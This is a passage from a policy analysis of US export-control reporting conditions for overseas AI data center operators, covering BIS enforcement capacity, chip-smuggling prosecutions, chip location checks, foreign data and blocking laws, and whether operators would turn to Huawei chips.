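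Losing American parts can force even a large foreign company to accept close supervision. But ZTE had lied while under a settlement with BIS, and the ban lasted only about three months, partly because President Trump intervened on its behalf. An operator backed by a friendly government might hope for similar help.

### What BIS can check

BIS has few people abroad to check operators' reports. In 2025 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research group. Congress gave BIS about $235 million for 2026, roughly 23 percent more than the year before, but new officers will still need permission to enter a foreign site. A license condition can secure the operator's permission in advance, though the host government may also have to agree. An officer on site could count chips and compare the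 operator's reports with its bills and power records.

BIS relies on chip sellers for much of the routine checking, and the sellers rely on the operator. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing rental contracts may not entitle the operator to the information it needs. An operator could therefore fail to report a training run without lying. BIS could reduce this risk by requiring the operator to add customer disclosure duties to its rental contracts before the chips arrive.

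Some companies and traders have lied, according to prosecutors:

- In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of misleading suppliers about who would use the servers they were buying. The case involved servers worth about $390 million, and officials said some had gone on to Malaysia.
- In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a smuggling case. The scheme involved at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s and used false shipping papers.
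- In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Supermicro over the diversion of servers to China. They said a company in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and that the conspirators had set out thousands of dummy servers to fool auditors.

Nobody knows how much diversion went undetected. CNAS estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

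Published figures for a single company can differ widely. The Tech Portal reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centers in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of NVIDIA chips over two years. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals and says some of the chips may have gone to China. Megaspeed denies diverting chips. The two figures may cover different periods or count different things.

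These cases mostly concern missing chips, and an operator has less reason to lie about an American tenant. Smugglers make money only if their lies work, while an operator can report a lawful training run and still collect its rent. A tenant that demands silence is a more likely problem. At $2 an hour per chip, a developer renting a whole site of 30,000 H100s would pay about $526 million a year, which would be all of the site's rental income. If the developer faced expensive duties for reaching a certain size, the operator might be tempted to accept a low figure without asking many questions.

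Location checks could confirm the part of a report that says where the chips are. A trusted server sends a signal to a chip and times the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so a reply within 5 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 500 kilometers away. A chip in China could not answer a server in Kuala Lumpur that quickly. If all 30,000 chips replied in time, BIS would know that the operator had not sent 10,000 of them to China while reporting only on the rest. But it would not learn who was renting the chips or whether the renters were training a model. The trackers that US authorities have reportedly hidden in some shipments would not reveal this either.

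### Local law and host governments

Local law may restrict what an operator can report. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation protects information about individuals. That would not normally include a corporate developer's name or the size of its training run, but it would include the names of the developer's beneficial owners. Under Article 48, a foreign authority's order does not by itself justify sending such data abroad, so the operator would need another legal ground. Alternatively, BIS could ask for owners' names only when the owners are companies.

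Blocking laws are harder to work around because they protect the state as well as the customer. French law prohibits companies from giving foreign authorities commercial or technical information that could harm France's security or essential economic interests. A report on an American company's training run probably would not cause such harm, but French authorities would have the final say. The EU's blocking statute is less of a concern because it applies to a list of US laws, mostly about Cuba and Iran, that does not include ECRA. China's Data Security Law requires companies to get official approval before giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement, so it could affect a Malaysian operator with a Chinese parent if the operator kept customer records there.

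If BIS excused reports that local law prohibits, as it did with customer lists in 2024, operators could avoid reporting by choosing countries with strict secrecy laws. BIS could instead require operators to get any necessary local approval before the chips ship. A duty on the developer would not need the foreign operator's cooperation.

Host governments may object even where no law prohibits the reports. Singapore said it was studying the details of the November rule. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, warned that the crackdown could end Southeast Asia's data center boom. Officials who have spent years attracting data centers may see customer reports as another reason for tenants to go elsewhere.

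Malaysia plans to collect some of the same information, and since July 2025 it has required permits to send American AI chips on to other countries. BIS could offer to share its data on chip numbers in return for help with inspections. BIS should be more careful with the training-run reports, since the American developer would not want details of its next model going to a second government.

Other governments could also copy the method. In October 2025 China announced that it would require licenses for some foreign-made goods containing as little as 0.1 percent Chinese rare earths, apparently imitating the American foreign direct product rule. It suspended the requirement a month later. If the United States uses chip licenses to ask what customers of Malaysian data centers are training, another country that supplies a necessary material could request the same information about customers of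 data centers in Texas.

### Whether buyers would go elsewhere

NVIDIA lobbied against the November rule, arguing that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States. A reporting condition might also backfire if operators responded by buying Chinese chips, because American companies would lose sales and BIS would not receive reports on those operators' customers.

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei's 910C chip has about four-fifths of the H100's peak 16-bit speed, so replacing 30,000 H100s would have taken about 38,000 910Cs, nearly a fifth of that maximum. Huawei reportedly planned to make around 600,000 in 2026, which would ease the shortage, but developers in China want those chips too.

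Chinese companies' behavior suggests that foreign operators still depend on American chips. These companies can buy from Huawei at home, but according to The Tech Portal, Reuters reported on November 12, 2026, that they were rushing to reserve capacity in overseas data centers ahead of the new rule. They may have been unable to get enough Huawei chips, but a Malaysian operator would face the same shortage. The operator is unlikely to give up NVIDIA chips to avoid a monthly report, though it might if BIS kept adding demands and Chinese chips kept improving.

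A developer could change countries much more easily than a data center operator could change chips. If BIS attached the condition only in places such as Malaysia and Saudi Arabia, a developer that wanted to keep a training run secret could rent the same NVIDIA hardware in Narvik, Norway, from an operator with no duty to report the run.
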